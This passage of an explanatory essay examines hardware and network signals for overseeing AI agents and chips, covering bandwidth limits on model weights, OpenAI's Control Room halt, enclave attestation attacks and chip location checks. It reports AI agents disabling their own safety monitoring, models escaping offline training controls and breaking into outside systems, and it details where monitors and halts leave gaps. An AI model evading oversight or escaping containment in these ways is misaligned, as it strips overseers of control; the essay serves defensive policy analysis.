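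Logs can also be incomplete. One example is OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent, which the company has withdrawn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, employers' compliance logs contained the conversations but not the agent's individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer, so an auditor could have read what an employee asked for without learning what the agent did.

All these signals depend on software that an intruder, and in some cases the agent itself, might be able to change. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). This is a good reason to prevent an agent from altering any signal of its own activity.

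### A separate screen and a button

Many agents ask the user before they do something important. Gemini requires the user to press the "buy" button, and *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet need the user's approval. These rules are only as reliable as the software that applies them, and Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission.

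Hardware confirmation moves the decision to a device that the agent doesn't control. A payment might work like this:

1. The agent prepares the payment and sends the details to a small device with its own screen.
2. The device works out from those details what the payment would do, and displays the amount and recipient.
3. The owner checks that this is what they want.
4. The owner presses a button on the device.
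5. The device signs those exact details with a secret key that never leaves it.
6. The bank checks the signature and makes the payment.

The last step makes the device hard to bypass. If the bank refuses every payment without a signature, an agent can't pay by another route, whether the agent runs on a laptop or in a data centre. Apple's exclaves similarly withhold the camera's pictures until the indicator is visible.

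The screen has to be a trusted path. A phone can provide one without a second device if a protected part of its processor draws the screen. Google added such a feature, Protected Confirmation, to Android in 2018 for phones with suitable hardware.

Some current products have part of this design. When Claude needs to log in to a website on a Mac, the password manager 1Password can ask the owner to approve the request with biometrics, such as a fingerprint. It then fills in the password without showing it to Claude. This protects the password well, but the owner approves only the login, not what Claude does afterwards.

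People who have to approve every click will soon approve them without reading, so asking about everything is safer only in theory. Anthropic's browser side panel starts in a mode where Claude works continuously and asks only when an action seems to need approval, so software decides what the owner sees.

### What Bybit's signers approved

In the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025. Bybit had used hardware confirmation. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and that at least three people had to approve each transaction.

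The signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to a wallet that Bybit used for daily business, according to Communications of the ACM. They reviewed it on a website run by Safe, which provided the wallet software. The attackers had altered the site to display the expected transfer while sending a different transaction to the signers' hardware wallets, the small devices that held their keys. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers had seen the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. The transaction they signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet and gave the attackers control of the wallet.

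The buttons, secret keys and signatures all worked. The failure came earlier, in steps 2 and 3, and anyone who could alter Safe's website could exploit it. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that one signer said he hadn't checked the transaction on the hardware wallet's own screen before signing. He had relied on the larger, more convenient screen, which the attackers controlled.

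Checking might not have saved him. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to blind signing as well as the altered website. In blind signing, the device can't translate a complicated transaction into words, so it shows a code that few people can interpret. A careful signer may notice that the transaction isn't the simple transfer they expected, but they can't tell what it is.

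Requiring several signers did not help Bybit much either. Suppose that each of three signers has a 10 percent chance of missing a false transaction. If they check independently, all three will miss it once in 1,000 attempts. But if they all rely on the same altered website, whatever deceives one will probably deceive the others. CertiK points out that attackers had stolen about $50 million from Radiant Capital four months earlier, also by showing signers legitimate-looking transactions while having them sign something different.

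Proof that a person pressed a button does not show that they understood what they approved. This matters even more with an AI agent, because the agent may both prepare the action and describe it. If the agent has misunderstood the task, or a malicious web page has misled it, its summary may contain the same error as the action. A confirmation screen should generate its text from the action itself.

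Hardware confirmation is best suited to actions that are rare, important and simple to describe. A payment of $40 to a named shop is easy to describe. A 300-line program or a change to a company's database is much harder, because a description short enough to read might leave out the part that matters.

A recent dispute over Meta's Muse agent concerned a much simpler approval. The columnist Jason Aten said that Muse had read private messages on his Mac, although he believed he had never turned on Full Disk Access, a setting that lets a program read nearly everything on the computer. Meta replied that Muse could read messages only if a user had enabled both that setting and a separate one for messages. MacDailyNews' *Apple to tighten Mac prompts when AI agents seek full-disk access* (2026) reports that Apple then promised controls that would require "very explicit user action". If Aten had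 given permission without realising it, such controls might have helped. A signed record of when permission was given and what the screen said at the time would have helped to settle the dispute.

### Turquoise lights on cars and signals on robots

Machines that act in public can't get approval from everyone nearby, but an automated car can use lamps to show other road users that it is driving itself. J3134, a recommended practice published in 2019 by the engineering standards body SAE International, recommends turquoise for these lamps. Turquoise is easy to distinguish from brake lights, turn signals and police lights.

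In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved turquoise lamps for cars with Drive Pilot, a system that can drive on some motorways while the person behind the wheel looks away. California's permit covered test cars, and Nevada's covered cars for sale. Mercedes argued that the lamps would help other drivers and would let police tell whether someone watching a film at the wheel was allowed to.

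Premise 1 is easier to satisfy in a car than on a laptop. The car has to hand control of the steering and brakes to the automated system, and its maker, which controls every part involved, can tie the lamp to that handover. But the lamp still depends on the car's software, so it is closer to a webcam light controlled by firmware than to one wired to the camera's power line.

Turquoise does not yet have one agreed meaning in the rules. The US federal lighting standard doesn't require these lamps, so Mercedes applied to individual states. It needed special permission to test them in Germany, because the international rules that European countries apply specify which lamps a car may have. In China, several manufacturers have sold cars whose turquoise lamps come on during driver assistance, when the driver must still watch the road. A pedestrian therefore can't tell from the colour alone whether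 anyone is supposed to be watching the road, so premise 4 fails even if every lamp works.

In a British survey of about 4,800 people that the researcher Jack Stilgoe described in 2022, 87 percent agreed that it must be clear to other road users when a vehicle is driving itself, compared with 44 percent of a smaller group of experts. One reason for caution is that people may take advantage of a car that they know will brake. Volvo planned to leave its test cars in London unmarked because one of its engineers expected other drivers to challenge them. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, found some support for this concern in a survey, though what people say they would do is weak evidence of how they drive.

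It is also uncertain how much pedestrians would use the information. In a study by Clamann, Aubert and Cummings (2017), people deciding when to cross in front of a van relied mostly on its distance and speed, even though it had an experimental display on its front. A lamp may therefore be more useful to police, or to investigators after a crash, than to pedestrians.

The owner of a home robot already knows that a machine is moving around the house, and may worry more that a person is controlling it. When 1X announced its NEO robot in October 2025, it said that an employee could operate the robot remotely for tasks it hadn't learned, and press reports described lights on its head that would show when this was happening. If the lights stayed off or showed the wrong colour, a stranger could look around someone's bedroom unnoticed. 1X also writes the software that controls the lights, so the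 owner has to take premise 2 on trust.

### Identifiers and activity logs

Someone who receives an email or an order from an AI agent can't see an indicator light on the agent's hardware, but the email or order can carry a label instead. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers that indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction and which one. It also proposes real-time monitoring of an agent's activity and logs that record some of what the agent receives and does. An identifier could point to further information, such as who developed the agent and who is responsible for it.

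*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) suggests giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single user's session, as well as to the product. If a malicious web page misled one user's agent, a shop could then block that instance without turning away other customers who use the same product.

Before OpenAI withdrew it, ChatGPT agent used a simple identifier. It signed every request it sent to a website, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, part of a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT. A website could check the signature against a key OpenAI had published, so a valid signature was good evidence that the request came from ChatGPT agent.

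A missing signature is much weaker evidence, because a person may have made the request or an agent's operator may have chosen not to sign it. A touch on a security key can show that a person was present, but an action without a touch did not necessarily come from an AI. Chan and colleagues recognise that people who run agents on their own machines may not cooperate, and suggest that the services that agents depend on could require identifiers.

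Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), develops this idea by proposing systems outside the agents themselves, including ways to link an agent to a person or company that is legally answerable for it, and separate channels for agents' traffic. If a bank accepted instructions only from an identified agent or from a person who had touched a security key, it would reject an unlabelled agent's instructions. The bank would then be enforcing premise 1 without a light wired to the AI.

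A person could get around such a rule by touching the key on an agent's behalf all day. The rule would also burden people who have no security key or can't easily use one, and websites that now allow anonymous visitors might start to require identification. This may be acceptable for a bank, but it would be a much larger change for a newspaper or a public forum.

Activity logs require less of everyone else, but it matters who keeps them. Chrome marks the pages that Gemini has visited with an icon in the browsing history, which the user can delete. The company that runs the agent can keep a fuller record, but then the party being checked holds the evidence. A full record is also sensitive. An agent that sorts its owner's email may log the words of everyone who wrote to the owner, and those people, like the barista whose conversation was recorded on a watch, have no say in it.

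## Signals that data is leaving

If an agent copies its owner's email to a distant server, the data has to travel over some connection, and a device on that connection can register it even if the activity log omits the transfer or the operator leaves off the agent's label. Premise 1, that the activity cannot happen without producing the signal, is therefore easier to satisfy for sending data than for most of what an agent does. Many sockets for network cables already have a small lamp that flickers as data passes.

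Exfiltration, which means moving data out of a device or data centre without permission, is harder to signal. A light can show that a machine is sending data, but not whether the transfer is permitted. That depends on what the data's owner has agreed to, which no one can determine by monitoring a cable.

### What a meter on the cable can observe

Computers send data in packets, small bundles that each carry a destination address. A meter on the cable leaving a building can count the packets, add up their sizes, record when they pass and read their addresses. If the meter is a separate device that takes no instructions from the computers behind it, an intruder who controls those computers can't falsify the count.

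The meter can't read the contents of encrypted packets. To inspect them, a company has to do so before encryption or give an inspection device the keys. Software then has to identify the data, so the inspection system lacks the simplicity that made the meter trustworthy. Even the destination address may reveal little, because many organisations rent servers from the same few cloud providers.

Suppose an engineer copies an AI model to a backup site overnight, and a week later a thief copies it to a server rented from the same provider. Both transfers are encrypted, about the same size and addressed to the same company, but the engineer's manager had approved only the first.

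The meter could store a list of approved destinations and light up when data goes anywhere else. That would bring the signal closer to what people care about (premise 4). But the light would stay off if a thief used an approved account, and it would come on for legitimate transfers if an engineer forgot to update the list.

### A terabyte and a password

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may be the most valuable file in an AI company's data centre. Someone who steals them can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards. The weights are very large, which makes them easier to protect.

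A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit, or a billion bits, per second would take about 2.2 hours to send it. At one megabyte per second, which is 125 times slower, the transfer would take 11.6 days.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabyte per second |
|---|---|---|---|
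| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 11.6 days |
| An hour of uncompressed speech | 115 megabytes | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 minutes |
| A transcript of that hour | 55 kilobytes | 0.4 milliseconds | 55 milliseconds |
| A password file | 1 kilobyte | 8 microseconds | 1 millisecond |

A meter that measures the volume of outgoing data can reveal the theft of a large model's weights, provided the usual traffic is small enough for an extra terabyte to stand out. A password file is a billion times smaller than the weights, and smaller than an ordinary web page, so its theft would go unnoticed. The same is true of most of what a private person would want to keep secret, such as a diagnosis or a message to a lawyer.

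A company can limit outgoing traffic and still serve customers, because text is compact. Sending answers to 10,000 people at once, at 30 words per second each and about six bytes per word, takes 1.8 megabytes per second. Even a thief who could use all of that capacity would need more than six days to extract the model's weights. A service that produces video would need far more capacity, so the limit would protect its weights less.

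However, a meter that shows only the current rate might never register anything unusual if the weights are sent out slowly. At a tenth of a megabyte per second, sending them would take 116 days. The meter also has to keep a running total over weeks or months.

A competitor can also copy much of a model's capability without taking its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert, industrial-scale distillation campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. A million answers of 1,000 words each would total about 6 gigabytes, less than 1 percent of the size of the weights in the example. They would also leave as ordinary replies to customers, so a meter would show only a busy service. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have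 cut the data these campaigns collect by 90 to 99 percent.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the computing environments that hold its model weights. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these limits as preliminary and, unlike many of the other new controls, experimental. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. Security systems could block traffic that looked unusual.

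Setting a limit also forced Anthropic's staff to find out how data was already leaving. This may have been the most useful early result, because recognising unusual traffic requires knowing what normal traffic looks like.

Another of the new controls deals with permission, which a meter can't measure. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The access then expires automatically. If Anthropic compared these approvals with the meter's readings, a terabyte leaving with no matching approval would be strong evidence of theft. The comparison would still miss theft by two employees who conspired, or by one who misled the approver about the reason.

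The security key is hardware, but Anthropic doesn't specify what enforces the bandwidth limit. This matters for premise 2, that the party being checked cannot suppress the signal. If the limit is a setting on computers an attacker has taken over, the attacker may be able to raise it. A separate device with its own controls would be much harder to defeat.

The limit covers only data that leaves over the network. Anthropic lists stolen devices among the attacks it considered, and a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anthropic's models also run on other companies' computers. According to the report, these partners must have equivalent security, and its examples include audit logs and access approvals but not bandwidth limits.

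Anthropic designed these protections against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, among others. It excluded the most capable state attackers and insiders with direct access to the systems that process the weights. These two groups are the most likely to have the patience for a slow transfer or the means to avoid the meter.

Anthropic didn't publish the limit, so outsiders can't repeat the arithmetic above for its models. The company says outside auditors reviewed an early design of the new controls and suggested important improvements. That is better than no review, but readers still have to rely on Anthropic's summary of what the auditors found.

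### OpenAI's offline training and its halt system

OpenAI has gone further with models still in training, after two of its systems reached the internet when they shouldn't have. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them offline. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The weak point was an internal service that fetched software components and was connected to the internet.

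OpenAI responded by pausing some of its research and rebuilding the networks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says the new network controls are meant to prevent a single compromised program or service from giving a model internet access. The work caused "great cost and delays".

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a faulty setting in the service that looks up internet addresses. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of OpenAI's reports, monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for about two and a half hours. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and added blocks in two independent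 layers.

A bandwidth limit gives people time to make a decision. In two and a half hours, 1.1 terabytes could leave over a connection of one gigabit per second, slightly more than the whole model in the earlier example. At one megabyte per second, only 9 gigabytes could leave, less than 1 percent of the model. The September connection was limited, and nothing in the account suggests that the agent tried to take any weights.

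OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the models use a stored version of the web instead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out three barriers, as 日本時事新聞 describes them:

- A sandbox restricts what the model's programs can do.
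- A virtual machine, a simulated computer, separates those programs from the real computer underneath.
- A boundary in the network and cloud systems cuts off the whole cluster of machines from the internet.

If OpenAI's monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and stops the job automatically. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the training environment. According to the headings in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, these models found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. These findings are good evidence that the tests were serious, and a reason to doubt that any one barrier is enough.

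The system that stops jobs is OpenAI's *Control Room*, which the company introduced in November. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job asks for more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
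4. It rejects the request, so the model produces nothing further.

This takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores the results of recent permission checks and may briefly rely on an old one. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects every request until Control Room is working again.

The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order to stop, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. At one gigabit per second, 4.4 gigabytes could leave in that time, which is less than half a percent of the terabyte of weights but more than four million files the size of the password. The halt can therefore protect a large model, but it is too slow to protect a small secret. It also stops only the model's output, not the network connection, so an ordinary program already copying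 files might continue.

Most of this protection is software, including sandboxes, virtual machines and Control Room. A network boundary can be either a setting in a cloud provider's system or the absence of a cable. Leaving out the cable rules out the kind of faulty setting that let the September agent get out.

OpenAI's software monitors try to detect data theft and unauthorised access, which a meter can't do, by examining what a model did and whatever reasoning is available to them. OpenAI estimated in August that this added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, while counting packets takes almost none. Software monitoring is also necessary when many agents run at once. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and no member of staff could have watched an indicator light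 for each one.

A meter is even less useful once OpenAI's employees start working with a new model outside the sealed environment. The model can then use the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so sending data out is part of its normal work. OpenAI says it pays particular attention at this stage to models that send confidential information to unapproved destinations. Identifying these transfers depends on knowing what the information is and who approved sending it.

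Outsiders can check more about OpenAI's past failures than about its present defences. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations of the July break-in, and OpenAI discloses some later incidents itself. But outsiders cannot confirm that a particular training cluster is offline today or that a halt takes 35 seconds.

### Cables that carry data one way

A data diode is a network link that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and only a light detector at the other, so software at the receiving end cannot send anything back along the fibre. Like a microphone kill switch, a data diode prevents the activity instead of reporting it.

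The direction in which data can flow determines what is protected. A power station operator might let readings out but no commands in, so that an attacker on the internet can't interfere with the machinery. A company protecting model weights needs the opposite, letting training data in but nothing out.

Diodes are awkward to use because computers normally confirm that they have received each part of a file. No confirmation can come back through a diode, so the sender has to add spare data or send the file more than once in case part of it is lost. Special software at each end handles this. Even if an intruder took over that software, the fibre would still carry light only one way.

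An inward-facing diode limits an agent much more if the agent needs the internet. A computer has to send a request to open a web page, and an agent behind the diode can't send one, so it can read only what someone has chosen to send in. A stored copy of the web, like the one OpenAI uses in training, would work behind a diode. But it goes out of date, and an agent can't use it to buy a train ticket or answer a customer.

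A company that sells access to a model has to move the weights out of the training cluster at some point. It could open another route for this, such as a drive that two people must sign for. Such transfers would be rare, so the signatures would not be much of a burden. But the data diode protects the weights only while every other route stays closed, so an extra cable would defeat it.

A link that physically can't carry much outgoing data would be a compromise. At 10 kilobytes per second, it could carry about 1,700 words of text each second, enough for an agent to send requests and short messages. A terabyte would take more than three years to send, but a password could still get out in a tenth of a second.

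### An upload light at home

A smart speaker or home camera contacts its maker's servers throughout the day to report that it is working or to check for updates. Suppose a speaker sends a two-kilobyte message every 30 seconds, and its upload light stays on for three seconds each time so that people can see it. Even in an empty house, the light would flash 2,880 times a day and be on for a tenth of the day. If a family also made 20 spoken requests a day, fewer than 1 flash in 100 would mean that the speaker was sending someone's voice.

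Each routine flash would be accurate, since the speaker is sending data every time. The light would still fail, because it indicates something the family doesn't care about.

The manufacturer could make the light ignore uploads under 10 kilobytes. Five seconds of uncompressed speech is about 160 kilobytes, so the light would come on even if the smart speaker compressed it to a tenth of that size. The threshold would work well for a camera too, because video is much larger than a status report. It might also suit the upload light reportedly planned for Apple's AirPods with cameras.

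But it would stop working if the speaker turned speech into text before sending it. Five seconds of speech is about 12 words, or 75 bytes, much smaller than the routine message. The same is true of a camera that reports only that a particular person has come home. As devices do more of their own processing, they can send less data and reveal just as much.

To signal those transfers, a device would have to identify the data's source before encrypting it, perhaps in an isolated processor like the one that runs Apple's exclaves. This would be a much better signal than a byte count, but the owner would have to trust the manufacturer's software to classify the data correctly.

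Someone who doesn't trust the manufacturer could use a home router made by another company. The router can record how much each device sends and to which addresses, but not what a phone sends over a mobile network. A weekly total would be more useful than a lamp. The speaker in this example would send about 40 megabytes of routine messages in a week, so if the router recorded 400 megabytes while the family was on holiday, they would have good reason to unplug the speaker and ask why.

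## Hardware evidence for an overseer who is not there

A family can read the router's total themselves and unplug the speaker if they object to it. A regulator checking an AI company's data centre in another country can't do either, and she can't see a lamp on a server there. She needs the evidence sent to her in a message, but the company controls the building, the computers and the cable that carries the message. Premise 5 requires that people who rely on a signal can verify it, so the message has to include proof of where it came from.

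### How a chip reports on itself

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about what it is and which software it is running. Suppose an AI company has promised the regulator that its servers will run only software that logs every training run. Attestation lets her check this from her office:

1. At the factory, the chip's maker fixes a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the chip's signature, but not to forge it.
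2. When the server starts, the chip measures the software as it loads. The measurement is a number of fixed length calculated from the code, and changing a single character of the code produces a different number.
3. The regulator sends a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs a report containing the measurement and the challenge.
5. The regulator checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the challenge is hers, and compares the measurement with that of the promised software.

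Without the challenge, the company could save an accurate report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send the old report on Friday. It could also invent a key and sign whatever it liked if there were no certificate.

If all the checks succeed, the regulator knows that a chip with a genuine key loaded exactly the promised code. This is much better evidence than a log the company keeps about itself. But the measurement shows only that the code matches a reference copy, so someone still has to read that copy and decide whether it does what the company says. Chips also usually measure software as it loads, so an intruder who exploits a bug later may leave the measurement unchanged.

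If the measurement includes the model's weights, the regulator can confirm which model is running. She still can't tell what it will do, because the same weights can produce a poem for one user and malicious code for another.

A chip also cannot show that no other machine is running. A company with 10,000 declared chips could send accurate reports from all of them while training a forbidden model on 2,000 more in a warehouse. The maker's sales records would help. If they show that the company bought 12,000 chips, the regulator can ask about the missing 2,000. The records would not include chips bought from a smuggler.

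### The attacks on data-centre enclaves

Cloud companies already use attestation. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell server chips with a form of secure enclave, which protects a customer's program and data from the company running the server. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia's version covers GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Before sending data, the customer asks for an attestation report to confirm that the enclave is real.

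In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks on these enclaves, each using a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The processors encrypt the data they store in memory, but according to SC Media, Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so the same data in the same place always looks the same once encrypted. Someone watching the connection can learn about the data from these repetitions.

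Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that the Battering RAM and WireTap attacks needed devices costing between $50 and $1,000. Battering RAM mainly tampers with the data, while WireTap only reads it. *TEE.fail* extended WireTap's approach to newer servers, also for less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

| Attack | Researchers' institutions | Memory type | Enclaves affected |
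|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | DDR4 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, Synkhronix | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's GPU protection through stolen keys |

WireTap and TEE.fail broke attestation by extracting the secret key it depends on. Both attacks required opening the server, and they changed the hardware around the processor without altering its approved software. An attacker with the key no longer needed the enclave. The WireTap researchers, quoted in another report by The Hacker News (2025), said the key would let an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" while running code without the enclave's protection. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker with keys taken by TEE.fail could also run AI programs outside Nvidia's protection and still pass the attestation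 checks.

This forgery would pass the regulator's checks. The signature would match the certificate, the challenge would be fresh and the measurement would be the expected one, yet the server could be running other software. If she kept a list of chips, she might notice several machines using the same key, but she wouldn't notice a key used by only one machine with the wrong software.

*TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel told customers the new research did not change its position that such physical attacks were out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. A full fix would probably require new processors, because the encryption is built into the hardware and the stronger kind is expensive. Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, could detect tampering with memory and used encryption that changed with each write, but on early chips it protected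 only about 128 megabytes. To protect hundreds of gigabytes on servers, Intel gave up some of those defences.

Keeping the server locked isn't a complete answer either. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclaves, lists a 2026 paper, whose title begins "Insecure Despite Proven Updated", on using software alone to extract the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. After such an attack, a customer might receive proof that a server had the latest security updates even though the key behind that proof was no longer secret.

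### When the operator is the suspect

The makers reasonably excluded physical attacks, given the customers they had in mind. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers, other customers and perhaps a dishonest administrator working remotely. The cloud company has locked rooms and cameras to stop anyone from opening the server, and protecting its reputation gives it good reason to do so.

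The regulator in the example is checking the company that owns the locked room, so the exclusion leaves out the party she most needs to worry about. Like an owner of Meta's glasses, the company can practise on spare hardware for as long as it likes, and the equipment costs a small fraction of the price of one data-centre GPU. It could also take the key from a server before the agreement began, leaving nothing for an inspector to find.

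Attestation still protects her against an intruder who has taken over the company's software, and against an employee who quietly changes the logging program without access to the machines. It also means more people would have to take part in a deception. But if the operator is determined to deceive her, she can trust a valid report only as far as she can trust the physical protection around the key.

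### Two designs for governable AI chips

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building such checks into AI chips in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argued that many chips already have much of what is needed, including attestation, and that the approach does not require secretly monitoring users or adding back doors.

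The proposal matches the strength of the protection to how willing a company is to cheat. A company that mostly wants to comply needs ordinary security. Tamper-evident hardware and occasional inspections may deter one that would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. Evidence of tampering won't deter a company prepared to cheat openly, so the hardware itself has to withstand the attack. The 2025 attacks make the second case harder than it looks, because a stolen key leaves no mark on the machine where somebody later uses it.

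*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, proposes a design with two main parts. A guarantee processor beside the AI chip would monitor the chip's activity and compare it with rules the parties had agreed on, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model. A secure enclosure around the chip and processor would resist attempts to open it and respond to them, for instance by erasing the secret keys.

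In one version, the guarantee processor sits on the path data takes into and out of the AI chip. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a processor that can block this exchange can enforce a limit as well as report on it.

The enclosure is the most important addition for the regulator because it is meant to keep the operator away from the connections that the 2025 attacks exploited. It would be hard to build, since AI chips give off a lot of heat and technicians must be able to replace faulty parts. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider adding hardware to existing chips, or changing only their firmware or software. Those options could be ready sooner, but firmware alone can't stop anyone from opening the case.

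The designers want the system to be open source so that rival governments can examine its design. To check that the manufacturer followed that design, the governments would have to take finished chips apart, which destroys them.

### A law about where chips are

American legislators have focused on something simpler, where a chip is. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

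The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after the law took effect to require them on covered chips. A later draft on the House Rules Committee's website allows several methods, including site inspections, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks by ping.

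A ping uses attestation and a clock. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond or less, the chip can't be more than 100 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but can't make the reply arrive too early. If the server is in Singapore, a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, couldn't pass as one in Singapore because the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds by fibre.

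The check relies on physics for the distance and on the chip's security for everything else. It locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the key can't leave the chip.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not always from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait. A delay of a tenth of a millisecond inside the server would add 10 kilometres to the possible distance.

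A House committee approved its version of the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, calls his approval the last one needed and summarises the chip bill's requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than 50 years.

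The word "or" could let a company comply with the final law by counting its own chips and certifying the result. An overseer would then be relying on the company's word, which hardware evidence was supposed to avoid.

### Nvidia's objections and the replies

Nvidia makes most of the chips used for advanced AI, so these proposals depend heavily on its cooperation. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the company's chips had no back doors or kill switches and should not have any. A kill switch here means a way to disable someone's chip remotely, unlike the privacy switches on laptops. He argued that any control built into a chip gives attackers a weakness to look for.

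Reber's main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys, allowing it to listen to users' calls. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the project failed. Reber accepted features like remote tracking of a lost phone, because the owner chooses to turn them on.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also warned that location checks could create new vulnerabilities in systems that use the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia also had foreign customers to consider. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had such functions.

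Later events have weakened the claim about feasibility. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits, and it already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool relies partly on communication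 delays, as a ping does.

*Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no starting date.

The security objection is stronger, but it applies much more to remote shutdown than to reporting. A chip can report its location without accepting shutdown commands. Unlike Clipper's keys, an attestation key signs reports and can't decrypt a customer's data, and nobody outside the chip needs a copy. A location check still adds some risk, because any code that handles outside messages may contain a bug. The added risk is probably small, since Nvidia's GPUs can already produce attestation reports.

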